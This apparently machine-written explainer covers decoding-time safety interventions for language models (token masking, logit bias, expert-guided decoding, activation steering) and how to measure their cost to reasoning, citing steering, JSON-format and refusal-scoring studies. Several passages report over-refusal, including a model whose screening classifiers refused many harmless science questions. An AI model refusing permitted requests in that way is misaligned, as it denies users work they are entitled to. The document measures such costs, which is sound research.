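# What Decoding-Time Safety Interventions Cost in Reasoning and Task Performance

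## What is a decoding-time safety intervention?

A decoding-time safety intervention aims to make a trained language model's output safer by changing how the model generates text, without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). "Decoding" means turning a model's predictions into text. These interventions appeal to developers partly because the main alternative, further training, has its own drawbacks. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, note that it is expensive, can reduce a model's general capabilities, and must be repeated whenever the safety goal or the underlying model changes.

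Intervening during generation avoids retraining, but it can make answers that were already harmless less helpful or less coherent. How it does so depends on where in the generation process the intervention occurs.

### How a model produces one token

The question "How do I kill a stuck process in Linux?" is harmless. A process is a running program, and "kill" is the usual word for stopping one, as well as the name of the command that does it (`kill`).

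Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list, called the residual stream, passes through the model's layers, often several dozen of them, and each layer reads it and adds to it. The values the layers compute are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

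Suppose only three tokens could plausibly start the answer: "Use" with a logit of 3, "You" with 2 and "Sorry" with 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software either draws one token at random in these proportions or takes the most likely one. It then adds that token to the text and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a particular end token or the text reaches a set length, according to *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods by Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024).

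A short answer takes a few dozen passes through this loop, but a model that first writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, may need thousands. Each new token becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so a change at one step can affect everything that follows.

### Where the four families act

Constrained decoding changes the model's token probabilities just before the next token is sampled. It sets the probability of every token that a rule or grammar forbids to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to one. Developers use it mostly for formatting. Welleck and colleagues explain that a parser runs alongside the model and admits only tokens that can continue a valid output, such as a phone number or data file. A list of banned words works in the same way. For example, an operator might ban the word "kill". Suppose the answer so far reads "Use the", and the model gives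 "kill" a probability of 80%, "command" 15% and "system" 5%. With "kill" removed, "command" rises to 75% and "system" to 25%. The answer may go on to recommend the system monitor, which would be fine. It may also continue with "command", after which the only correct next word is the forbidden one.

The rule need not be a word list. Einbinder and colleagues train a classifier to estimate, for each candidate token, the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model carries on from there as usual. Their method removes every token whose estimate falls below a threshold *c*:

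new probability of a token = (old probability ÷ *Z*) if *V* ≥ *c*, and 0 otherwise

Here *V* is the classifier's estimate and *Z* is the total probability of the remaining tokens. An accurate classifier would allow "kill" in the Linux answer but block it in a threat.

Other methods work one step earlier, changing the logits to make tokens more or less likely without ruling any out. The simplest is a logit bias, a fixed amount that the operator adds to or subtracts from the logits of chosen tokens (a negative bias is also called a penalty). Adding 2 to the logit of "Sorry" in the example above raises its probability from 9% to 42%, the same as "Use". This would be useful if the question were about building a bomb, but it is unhelpful here.

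A fixed bias takes no account of context, so some methods let other models set the adjustment afresh at every step, which amounts to mixing several probability distributions. One such method, DExperts, uses an "expert" model trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text. In terms of logits:

new logit = old logit + *α* × (expert's logit − anti-expert's logit)

A larger *α* gives the two helpers more influence. SafeDecoding applies a similar idea to safety. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), it compares the original model's predictions with those of a small safety-trained expert and raises the probability of the tokens identified as safe by the comparison.

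Guided generation uses a reward model, a classifier or a judge to choose or revise continuations. Reward-augmented decoding, which Welleck and colleagues describe, appends each of the *k* most likely next tokens to the text so far and scores the results with a reward model. It then adds a multiple of each score to the corresponding token's logit and samples from the adjusted distribution. This is a safety intervention if the reward model gives toxic text low scores. Guidance can also operate on longer stretches of text. In RAIN, the model evaluates its own partial output, and the software rewinds to an earlier point if the evaluation is poor.

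Filtering by a score leaves the odds between acceptable tokens unchanged, whereas re-weighting by the score can shift them. Suppose two tokens have estimated chances of a safe ending of 0.95 and 0.85. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 keeps both and doesn't change the odds between them. A common form of re-weighting instead multiplies each token's probability by exp(*λV*), where *V* is the token's estimated chance of a safe ending and *λ* sets the strength. With *λ* at 5, the odds shift by a factor of about 1.65 towards the first token. Einbinder and colleagues add that this form can amplify errors in the estimates, whereas errors affect the filter only when they push a token across the threshold. The filter loses that advantage when many tokens have values close to the threshold.

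Activation steering acts earliest of all, while the layers are still computing and no logits exist yet. In its basic form it adds a vector to the residual stream:

new activations = old activations + *α* × *v*

The vector *v* is a direction that researchers have linked to a behaviour, such as refusing, and *α* is the steering strength. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* lists several ways to use steering for safety. Some add a fixed vector taken from a safety-trained model, some adjust the strength for each input, and others keep the activations within boundaries that researchers estimate to be safe. Unlike a logit bias, steering doesn't require anyone to choose which tokens to promote. The added vector passes through the remaining layers, which determine how it changes the scores of tokens such as "Sorry" or "kill".

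These categories overlap. Value-filtered decoding uses a classifier, as guided generation does, but removes tokens. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) presents SafeInfer, which first adds a safety vector to the activations and then re-weights the output distribution. Which methods people can use also depends on their access to the model. Welleck and colleagues observe that commercial interfaces often offer ban lists and logit bias but increasingly withhold the full next-token probabilities. Steering requires access to the model's internals. These access limits are one reason much of the research uses open models.

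### How this differs from training, prompting and filtering

Safety training, by contrast, changes the weights, typically by training the model on examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals. Its side effects on reasoning are well documented. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 safety examples. Its average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 56.3% when the examples contained long reasoning, and to 32.5% when they contained short, direct refusals. The direct refusals also reduced the share of harmful answers much further, from 60.4% to 0.8%, while the long-reasoning examples reduced it to 30.8%.

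In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) define this "safety tax" as the drop in a model's average reasoning score after safety training, counted as zero if the score doesn't fall. The tax may not be inevitable, since they also report a training method that avoids it by correcting safety updates that would otherwise lower the score. Decoding-time interventions leave the weights unchanged, but they may still lower reasoning scores.

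A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's question, such as an instruction to decline requests about weapons. Like a decoding-time intervention, it doesn't change the weights, but the model processes it as ordinary input, so the layers, the logits and the rule for drawing tokens work as they would for any other text.

Filters have more in common with decoding-time interventions, and some researchers group the two together. *CARE* (2025), for example, counts both as safety alignment at "test time", meaning after training. Filters such as Llama Guard and WildGuard are language models fine-tuned to classify prompts or responses as harmful. They either pass a finished answer or withhold it, and, as Einbinder and colleagues point out, do not determine what the model should write instead. A filter can therefore block a good answer about Linux, but it cannot introduce a mistake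 into an answer it passes. An intervention during generation can prevent the model from giving a good answer and can also introduce mistakes into the answer it gives.

### Kinds of cost

Capability cost is the drop in performance on harmless tasks that an intervention causes. Researchers usually report it in percentage points of accuracy, but quite different problems can produce the same figure.

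The most obvious failure is a wrong answer, such as a command that does not exist or a calculation in which an early slip carries through to the result. Over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, is a separate failure, and questions with alarming words such as "kill" are likely candidates for it. Many tests mark a refusal as incorrect, so a model that refuses more often can appear to have become worse at mathematics. An intervention can also make the text incoherent, for instance by causing repetition or broken sentences, whether or not the text still contains the right answer.

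Damage to calibration is harder to see. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers often compute this confidence from token probabilities, which several of these methods alter directly. In the earlier example, a bias raised the probability of "Sorry" from 9% to 42% without any new information about the question.

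The interventions also vary widely in how much time and computation they need. DExperts runs two additional models at every step. Reward-augmented decoding needs a reward score for each of the *k* candidates, and rewinding throws away text the model has already generated. Adding a steering vector takes only a small extra calculation once researchers have found the vector. Constrained decoding can save time, because when the grammar allows only one token, the software can accept it without running the model.

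An intervention does not necessarily have any of these effects. Einbinder and colleagues count an intervention as unnecessary if the original response would have been safe, and they choose their threshold to limit how often this happens. But an unnecessary intervention may produce a response that is as correct as the original, so measuring the loss of capability requires checking the answers.

### The benchmarks

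Much of the evidence on capability cost comes from five public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions:

- GSM8K contains school mathematics problems in words, most of which take several steps to solve.
- MMLU tests knowledge with roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, by the count in *GIM* (2026).
- MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with more answer options and more demanding reasoning.
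- IFEval tests instruction following. *LIFT* (2026) describes it as 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can check.
- HumanEval asks for short pieces of code and runs them against tests.

All five are old for this field and easy for current frontier models. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and o1 reached 91.8% in December 2024, according to the timeline in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported MMLU scores for more recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 158 benchmarks by how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave and how widely their scores are reported for capable models. MMLU-Pro came 57th, HumanEval 113th, MMLU 126th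 and GSM8K 140th. Of the 117 models in the sample, only ten had a reported GSM8K score and only four a HumanEval score. For IFEval, *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that most models overfit to a small set of constraints and have trouble with new ones.

The tests can still measure how much an intervention reduces capability, because researchers compare the same model with and without it, and many of the models are small enough that losing ability would lower their scores. But a model that solves GSM8K problems easily could lose some ability before its score changes, so a small drop on an easy test does not rule out a larger drop on harder tasks.

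## How can its cost be measured fairly?

Whether an intervention appears to "preserve capability" depends on the test used. The same steering vector can leave a model's MMLU score unchanged and lower its GSM8K score, because the two tests expose the model to the vector in different ways. The result also depends on the strength of the intervention, the number of questions, and how the scoring software extracts answers and counts refusals.

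Bhandari and Wade (2026) ran into several of these problems in *Steering Under Compression*. They steered four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). One set of vectors made the text more positive or negative in every model except Gemma, and another made the models' reasoning longer or shorter. Neither sentiment nor reasoning length is a safety behaviour, so the costs they found may not carry over to safety steering, but the measurement problems do. They also tested compressed versions of each model, which store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory.

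### Equal effects instead of equal settings

The simplest comparison, which checks which of two models loses more accuracy at the same steering strength, is rarely fair because the same strength can be a much larger relative change in one model than in the other. At the layers that Bhandari and Wade steered, the residual stream vector had an average length of about 267 in Qwen and 9.4 in Llama. A steering vector of length 4 is therefore about 1.5% of the average length in Qwen and 43% in Llama.

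Stating the strength relative to the residual stream helps, but models differ in how large a relative change they tolerate. In the reasoning-length experiments, Qwen generated text normally up to a strength of 40, or 15% of its residual stream, while Llama did so up to 8, or 85%. The usable range also depends on the behaviour, so *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) compares the total change across each behaviour's usable range rather than the change per unit of strength.

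A matched-effect comparison chooses the strength by its result. Bhandari and Wade define the cost of steering as:

capability cost = cap(0) − cap(α\*)

The cost of steering is cap(0) − cap(α\*), where cap(0) is the model's accuracy without steering and cap(α\*) is its accuracy at α\*, the strength at which the target behaviour reaches a set level. A model that scores 88% without steering and 85% at α\* has a cost of 3 percentage points. If one method needs a strength of 2 to reach that level and another needs 20, a fair comparison measures the first method's cost at 2 and the second's at 20.

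Bhandari and Wade set the target effect at half the largest effect they saw in the uncompressed model. If steering to that target lowered performance by 10 points or more, they tried 40% of the largest effect, then 30%. They then found the steering strength each compressed version needed to reach the same target.

Steering sentiment at the matched level lowered the GSM8K scores of the uncompressed Qwen, Llama and Mistral models by 2 to 5 points each. The selection rule partly guaranteed small drops, since it accepted only levels that lowered scores by less than 10 points. But most runs passed at the half-effect level, so the rule lowered the target in only a minority of Llama and Mistral runs. Because each level is a fraction of a model's own largest effect, the method matches versions of the same model better than different models.

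On average, compression changed the performance loss from steering only slightly. The loss was 1.0 point smaller with 8-bit weights than in the uncompressed models (90% confidence interval from 2.6 points smaller to 0.7 larger). With 4-bit weights it was 1.7 points smaller, but the interval, from 6.7 smaller to 3.3 larger, is too wide to rule out a meaningful change.

The accuracy a model loses to steering can be misleading unless readers also know its accuracy before steering. Before any steering, 4-bit compression alone cut Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from 0.545 to 0.365, a much larger loss than sentiment steering caused in any uncompressed model. Yet the loss from steering appeared to be 8 points smaller in the 4-bit version than in the uncompressed one. Bhandari and Wade attribute this partly to the compressed model having less accuracy to lose. That probably isn't the full explanation,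 because steering lowered uncompressed Mistral's accuracy by about 5 points at most. A loss 8 points smaller would mean that steering slightly improved the compressed model. Chance may have contributed. Someone who saw only the losses from steering might choose 4-bit Mistral, although it was by far the least accurate model in the study.

### Why MMLU can miss the damage

Bhandari and Wade planned to measure capability with MMLU but switched to GSM8K after finding that MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength they tried.

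The reason is how the software scored the test. It ran the model once over each question and its options, then took the answer from the scores for the next token. Bhandari and Wade added their vector only at the last token, so they applied it once per MMLU question, at one layer, and the model processed every earlier token as usual. The later layers could still use those earlier tokens to pick the right letter.

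Steering has many more chances to cause errors in a GSM8K solution because the vector is applied to each new token as the model processes it. A 200-token solution receives the vector about 200 times, and any error becomes input for later steps. When Bhandari and Wade steered every position of the MMLU prompt instead of only the last, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four options.

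MMLU can reveal damage when an intervention acts on the whole prompt. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports such tests on Llama-3.3-70B. One method for making the model more honest lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, while another kept it within about 3 points of the original.

Some methods that act on the logits cannot change a model's MMLU score if the software compares only the logits of A, B, C and D. A bias on "Sorry" or a ban on "kill" leaves those four logits unchanged, even though it may change the model's written answers.

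### What a single setting hides

The reasoning-length experiments show that testing at one setting can mislead, because the result depends on whether that setting is above or below the strength at which the model fails. When Bhandari and Wade steered uncompressed Qwen towards longer reasoning, its median answer grew from 203 tokens to 258 at a strength of 40. At higher strengths, answers began to run on towards the 2,048-token limit, and eventually none ended properly. Steering towards shorter reasoning failed more abruptly. It reduced length by at most 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before stronger steering made the models stop immediately and produce empty answers.

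A model that breaks down under steering can also appear to have improved. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) tests steering against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Mistral 7B worked normally at steering strengths from −2.5 to 2.5 but broke down at −6 and at 6 or more. An empty or looping answer contains no flattery, so a fall in sycophancy at extreme strengths may only mean that the model has stopped giving usable answers.

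Bhandari and Wade found with their own measure that matching effects does not remove this problem. Their rule used the largest effect on the curve, which for reasoning length was often the collapse to zero tokens, so α\* could fall on the edge of the collapse. The average cost was 8 points where fewer than 5% of answers failed at the strengths on either side of α\*, and 53 points where at least 30% failed.

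To fix this, Bhandari and Wade ignored strengths at which more than 10% of answers failed. Lengthening then lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.3 points in the uncompressed models, but 8-bit Llama still lost 23 points on average, with wide variation between runs. These figures are rough, partly because accuracy had not been measured close to the new α\* for Qwen and Gemma. They could not calculate a matched-effect accuracy loss for shortening because every model collapsed before reaching even the lowest target level.

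### How many questions are enough?

A few hundred questions are too few to measure a drop in accuracy of 2 to 5 percentage points with much precision. Suppose a model answers 170 of 200 questions correctly without steering and 164 with it, a drop of 3 points. If the two scores came from different sets of questions, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 7 points either side of that estimate.

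Using the same questions both times usually narrows the interval, because only the questions whose result changes contribute to the difference. Let *b* be the number that go from right to wrong, *c* the number that go from wrong to right, and *n* the total. The cost is (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*, and its standard error is approximately:

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

If 12 answers became wrong and 6 became right, the standard error is 2.1 points, and the interval runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 7. With 1,300 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from a loss of 1.4 points to a loss of 4.6.

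Results also vary by chance because the steering vector depends on the examples researchers use to build it. Bhandari and Wade therefore repeated each experiment five times with fresh examples and questions, but their results for individual models remained uncertain. For Llama, the 90% interval for the effect of 8-bit compression on the performance loss from steering ran from 3.9 points less to 6.3 points more. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) argues that evaluations in general should report such intervals, which were mostly missing from question-and-answer tests at the time.

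To claim that an intervention preserves capability, researchers should state the largest loss they would accept and show that the interval rules out anything worse. An interval that includes zero is not enough, since a small enough study will often produce one even when there is a real loss. Bhandari and Wade applied a similar rule to compression, with a margin of 3 points in either direction, and only the combined 8-bit result met it.

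### Answers that the software cannot read

When a model writes out its answer, a program called a parser finds the final result in the text. Bhandari and Wade's first parser missed some correct answers that ended in a bare number. Correcting it changed the scores of 1,644 answers in the sentiment experiments from wrong to right, and none from right to wrong. One Llama run that had failed the 10-point rule at every level passed after the correction.

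These errors would largely cancel out if they were equally common with and without the intervention, but interventions often change how a model words its answer. A model steered towards cheerfulness might finish with "The answer is 42. Happy to help!", and a parser that requires the text to end in a number would mark this wrong.

Parsing errors can also make an intervention look better than it is. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) examines how models perform when they read or write in compressed language. On the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, its parser read only 49% of Gemma-4-E4B's answers in the ordinary condition, but 88% in a compressed one, so some of the apparent gain in accuracy came from the parser. The study does not report such gains where the parser read fewer than 95% of the ordinary answers.

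How often parsers fail to extract an answer varies widely between models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a standard parser failed on 0.1% of MMLU answers from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and on 94.1% of those from a 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM model.

### Separating refusals from wrong answers

*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, marks refusals as wrong so that models cannot raise their scores by skipping difficult questions. That makes sense for an exam, but it can hide whether an intervention made a model refuse more often or answer more questions incorrectly.

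Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and an intervention reduces this to 72. The model may have refused 20 questions and answered 72 of the other 80 correctly, which is still 90% accuracy on the questions it answered. Or it may have answered all 100 and made 18 more mistakes. Extra refusals call for a more selective intervention, while extra mistakes suggest damage to the model's reasoning, so refusals should be counted separately. Accuracy on answered questions can still mislead if the model refuses the hardest ones. The fairest comparison therefore uses only the questions the model answered both with and without the intervention.

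How refusals are scored can greatly change a model's benchmark results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used classifiers to screen prompts before they reached the model. This is not a decoding-time intervention, but it creates the same scoring problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when a second model answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when those refusals counted as failures. A similar scoring change had a smaller effect on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, lowering the next version's result from 85.02% to 79.03%, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

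Multiple-choice tests, by contrast, may hide refusals. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For some open-ended questions, Llama refused in most of its ten attempts, but it almost always chose a letter when the same questions came with answer options. Its preference for the correct letter rose sharply in layers 15 to 18, whereas in the open-ended version the signs of refusal built up gradually from about layer 11. Refusing these questions may well be right, but the multiple-choice format could also hide refusals of harmless ones.

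### A standard for reading the results

A finding about capability cost deserves more weight if it meets these conditions:

- The model writes out its answers, and the researchers report refusals, unreadable answers and answers that never end separately from mistakes.
- The comparison matches the effect on the target behaviour, covers a range of strengths and includes the accuracy without the intervention.
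- The final test uses questions, and preferably whole benchmarks, that played no part in choosing the setting. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose settings to limit losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks to 3 points, yet GSM8K accuracy still fell by 10 points on average.
- Each cost has a confidence interval, and any claim of no meaningful cost states how large a loss would count as meaningful.
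- The study includes a prompting baseline, meaning a version in which a written instruction asks for the same behaviour. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, found no steering method that beat prompting on the overall balance of effect and side effects. Bhandari and Wade did not include this comparison, so their small cost for sentiment steering does not show that steering was better than simply asking for a more positive answer.

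## Does restricting the allowed output make reasoning worse?

Constrained decoding can make reasoning worse if its rule applies to the text in which a model works out its answer, and it makes a correct answer impossible if the rule forbids that answer. Otherwise, it does not lower the chance of a correct answer, but it can raise the chance of a wrong answer much more than the chance of a correct one. Most of the evidence comes from rules about format, such as requiring valid JSON, and very little comes from rules about safety.

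### From one token to a whole answer

Researchers often call constrained decoding "masking" because the software hides the forbidden tokens. At each step *t*, the software divides the probability of every remaining token by Zₜ, the total probability of those tokens before the division. In the earlier Linux example, Zₜ was 0.2 after the ban on "kill", so each remaining token became five times as likely.

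Over a whole answer Y that obeys the rule, these divisions multiply:

P_C(Y) = P(Y) ÷ ∏Zₜ

P(Y) is the probability that the model writes Y without the mask, P_C(Y) is the probability with it, and ∏Zₜ is the product of the Z values at each step of Y. If the mask leaves 0.5 of the probability at one step, 0.8 at another and all of it at the rest, the product is 0.4 and the answer becomes 2.5 times as likely. If the mask removes nothing at any step, every Z is 1 and the answer's probability stays the same. The product varies between answers, so a mask can boost a bad answer more than a good one.

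### Losses in strict formats

Much of the worry that masking harms reasoning comes from *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), in which Tam, Wu and colleagues compared ordinary written answers with three kinds of structured output. The loosest let the model answer in plain language and then convert the answer to the required format. A stricter one asked for the format in the prompt but did not enforce it. The strictest used "JSON mode", a setting that makes the output valid JSON and that the researchers assumed works by masking. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3-8B.

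Stricter formats generally lowered scores on three reasoning tasks: GSM8K math problems, a puzzle about objects that change places, and Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of several words. One of the largest drops came mostly from the order of the output fields rather than from forbidden tokens. On Last Letter, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before writing any reasoning that could have helped.

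Some large losses also occurred without any enforcement. Llama-3-8B scored 75.1% on GSM8K in plain text, 64.7% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 48.9% when the prompt also specified the fields. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87.0% to 23.4% when the prompt specified the fields, but 60% of its JSON answers to GSM8K failed to parse, which may account for much of that fall. Parsing failures can't account for all the losses in the study, since GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash had almost none on the reasoning tasks.

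A later test with GPT-4o mini included a setting that guarantees output in a given structure. On GSM8K, the model scored 94.6% in plain language, 87.2% when the prompt asked for a format, and 91.7% when the software enforced one. On Last Letter, it scored 86.1% with enforcement and 83.1% in plain language. Scores varied by several points between wordings of the prompt, so the smaller differences mean little, but the results do not suggest that enforcing a format hurt accuracy more than asking for one.

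Tam and colleagues also found that JSON mode matched or beat the other methods on several classification tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, became much better at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. They suggest that restricting the possible answers prevents errors in the final choice when the model has little to work out in writing.

### Room to work out the answer

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why a narrow format can prevent a model from solving a problem. Suppose a model has to determine whether any route leads from one place to another on a map of one-way streets. If the grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model must decide in a single pass through its layers. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model can do only a fixed number of calculations one after another, however large the map.

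They prove that a model under such a rule can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. The route problem lies outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals another class, NL, and researchers widely believe the two differ. A model that may write intermediate steps does not have this limit. For any step-by-step procedure that takes a reasonable number of steps, some model of fixed depth can carry it out by writing one token per step.

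This result is about what models can do in principle, and it applies only when the rule leaves no room for reasoning before the answer. It does not predict how many points a particular model will lose on GSM8K, and many questions need so little computation that one pass is enough.

Banerjee and colleagues address this problem by adding a free-text part to the front of the grammar, so that the model can reason before answering in the required form. Their method, CRANE, switches masking off while the model reasons and on when it writes a formula. In one example, the model had to write a formula for the cost of hiring a vehicle. With masking throughout, it wrote a valid formula with the wrong content, and without masking it reasoned soundly but made a syntax error in the formula. With CRANE, both the syntax and the content were correct. On two tests of mathematical and logical reasoning, CRANE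 improved accuracy by up to 10 points over both alternatives.

### Is it the mask or the request?

A fair test of masking must keep the prompt the same, because asking for JSON can change an answer even when the software forbids nothing. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) ran such a test in *The Format Tax*, using six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered competition mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

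Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. The researchers found a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format they tested. In 36 of those 39, the request alone was enough to produce the effect. Masking raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve reasoning.

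The format request seems to lower accuracy partly by changing how much the models write. About 71% of the structured answers were shorter than the same model's free-form answers, and the typical difference was 162 tokens. Answers were most likely to change from right to wrong when their length changed the most, in either direction. This fits the CRANE argument, although here the models had room to reason but used less of it.

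Separating the reasoning from the formatting recovered most of the loss. When a model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second step, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and fell in two. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad first raised accuracy in 43 combinations but lowered it in 11. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, two of the newer closed models in the study, lost no accuracy on average even without these measures. A causal analysis cited in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also casts doubt on a general format effect, finding none in 43 of 48 scenarios.

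### Why a mask cannot hurt a permitted answer

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking cannot lower the chance of a correct answer under certain conditions. The prompt, the required format and the reasoning the model has already written must stay the same, and the rule must allow the correct answer and leave at least one possible token at every step.

The proof follows from the formula above, which gives the correct answer, Y\*, a probability of P(Y\*) ÷ ∏Zₜ with the mask. Each Zₜ is a share of the total probability, so each Zₜ and their product are above 0 and at most 1. Dividing by the product therefore can't make P(Y\*) smaller. If the mask removes any token that the model might have written in place of the next correct one, the product is below 1 and the correct answer becomes more likely.

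A similar argument applies to the many systems that always take the most likely token instead of drawing at random. If the model would have written the correct answer without the mask, each token of that answer was already the most likely one. The mask allows all of those tokens and only removes others, so the answer stays the same.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on eleven open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten worked on the problems, and the largest, Qwen3-32B, extracted answers from other models' reasoning. The tasks were GSM8K, Last Letter, a version of Last Letter with eight names instead of four, and problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. Whenever the prompt and format were the same, masking tokens to enforce the format and rule out invalid answers did at least as well as no masking.

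The largest gain from ruling out invalid answers was 17.4 points. Llama3-8B scored 53.6% on Last Letter when it reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. Enforcing the JSON format made no difference because the model already wrote it correctly, but requiring the answer to contain exactly four letters raised the score to 71.0%. In one case, a model had correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, but answered "oya", and the rule prevented it from stopping after three letters. In another, the rule removed the spaces from "H E N E".

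These gains come mostly from copying the result of the reasoning correctly; the reasoning itself was the same with and without the mask. The gains also depend on knowing something about the right answer in advance, in this case its length. A safety rule rarely includes such information about a harmless question. It may exclude a dangerous answer, but it usually won't help the model choose the correct one from those that remain.

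The scoring method also affects how much masking appears to help. When prompted to reason inside JSON, Gemma2-9B scored 0% on GSM8K without masking and 86.7% with it. Without masking, the scoring software could read only 0.2% of the model's answers. The software rejected outputs that departed from the required format, including valid JSON inside a Markdown code block, which many real systems would accept. Lee and colleagues scored answers more leniently. Their software searched for an answer when the format was wrong, and a language model judged the mathematics. Correcting the format therefore raised scores less in their tests, which may help explain why they found a small loss from masking.

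### Where the proof stops applying

The simplest way a rule can lower performance is by forbidding a correct answer, which can happen by accident. If a scorer accepts JSON inside a code block but the mask requires the output to start with a brace, the mask blocks answers the scorer would have marked correct. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that the rule must allow every format the designer considers correct.

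The same problem arises when a question has several acceptable answers, because the proof considers the probability of only one. Suppose the answer is one half, and a model writes "1/2" with a probability of 50%, "0.5" with 40% and the incorrect "0.25" with 10%, so it is right 90% of the time. A rule that permits only decimals raises "0.5" to 80% and "0.25" to 20%. The permitted correct answer is now twice as likely, but the model is right only 80% of the time. Open-ended questions have many good answers, so a ban on certain words or phrases can easily remove some of them.

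In a small experiment close to such a ban, Nguyen and colleagues asked four Qwen models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then prohibited both words and allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Any substitute with the right sentiment counted as correct. Accuracy fell from 81.6% to 76.0% in the smallest model and by about 9 points in each of the others. A 9-point loss is considerable on a task with two possible answers, though the researchers call the result promising for content filtering because the models usually still conveyed the right judgement. The prohibited words probably held nearly all the probability, so the choice depended on small differences between words the model would almost never have used.

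The proof also does not cover masks that change the reasoning. On the AIME problems, forcing Qwen3.5-4B to begin with "Let's think step by step" reduced its score from 62.2% to 55.6%. The same rule slightly raised the scores of the other three models tested, and scores varied enough between runs that none of these differences is very reliable. Still, a forced line of reasoning is not guaranteed to be as good as the one the model would have produced without the mask.

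Lee and colleagues found a much clearer case in GPT-5.4 nano, an OpenAI model. Asking it for XML lowered its score on the mathematics problems by only 2.7 points, but enforcing an XML grammar lowered it by 59.4 points. When grammars enforced formats other than JSON, the model wrote about 50 to 90 tokens instead of 130 to 200 and filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. An older model, GPT-5 nano, scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar, so the problems were still solvable in that format. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model to write structured output mainly in JSON.

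A rule that seems to concern only layout can affect reasoning. The XML grammar banned only "<" and ">" from the reasoning field, because those characters mark the start and end of a field, so a model could not write an inequality in the usual way.

### How masking can favour the worse path

A mask can satisfy all the conditions of the proof and still lead to a bad choice. Suppose a model starts its answer on path A with probability 0.6 and on path B with probability 0.4, but only 10% of the continuations from A are valid, compared with 90% from B.

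Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and that 10% of its continuations from A and 90% from B are valid. Both starts can lead to a valid answer, so a mask that blocks only invalid continuations allows both. The model still picks A 60% of the time, and the mask then forces it into one of the few valid endings. If the model instead writes freely and retries until its output is valid, A accounts for about 14% of the valid outputs. This is because a valid answer has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 through A and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 through B, and 0.06 ÷ 0.42 is about 14%.

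| Outcome | No mask | Masking | Resampling until valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answer through A | 6% | 60% | 14% |
| Valid answer through B | 36% | 40% | 86% |
| Invalid output | 58% | 0% | 0% |

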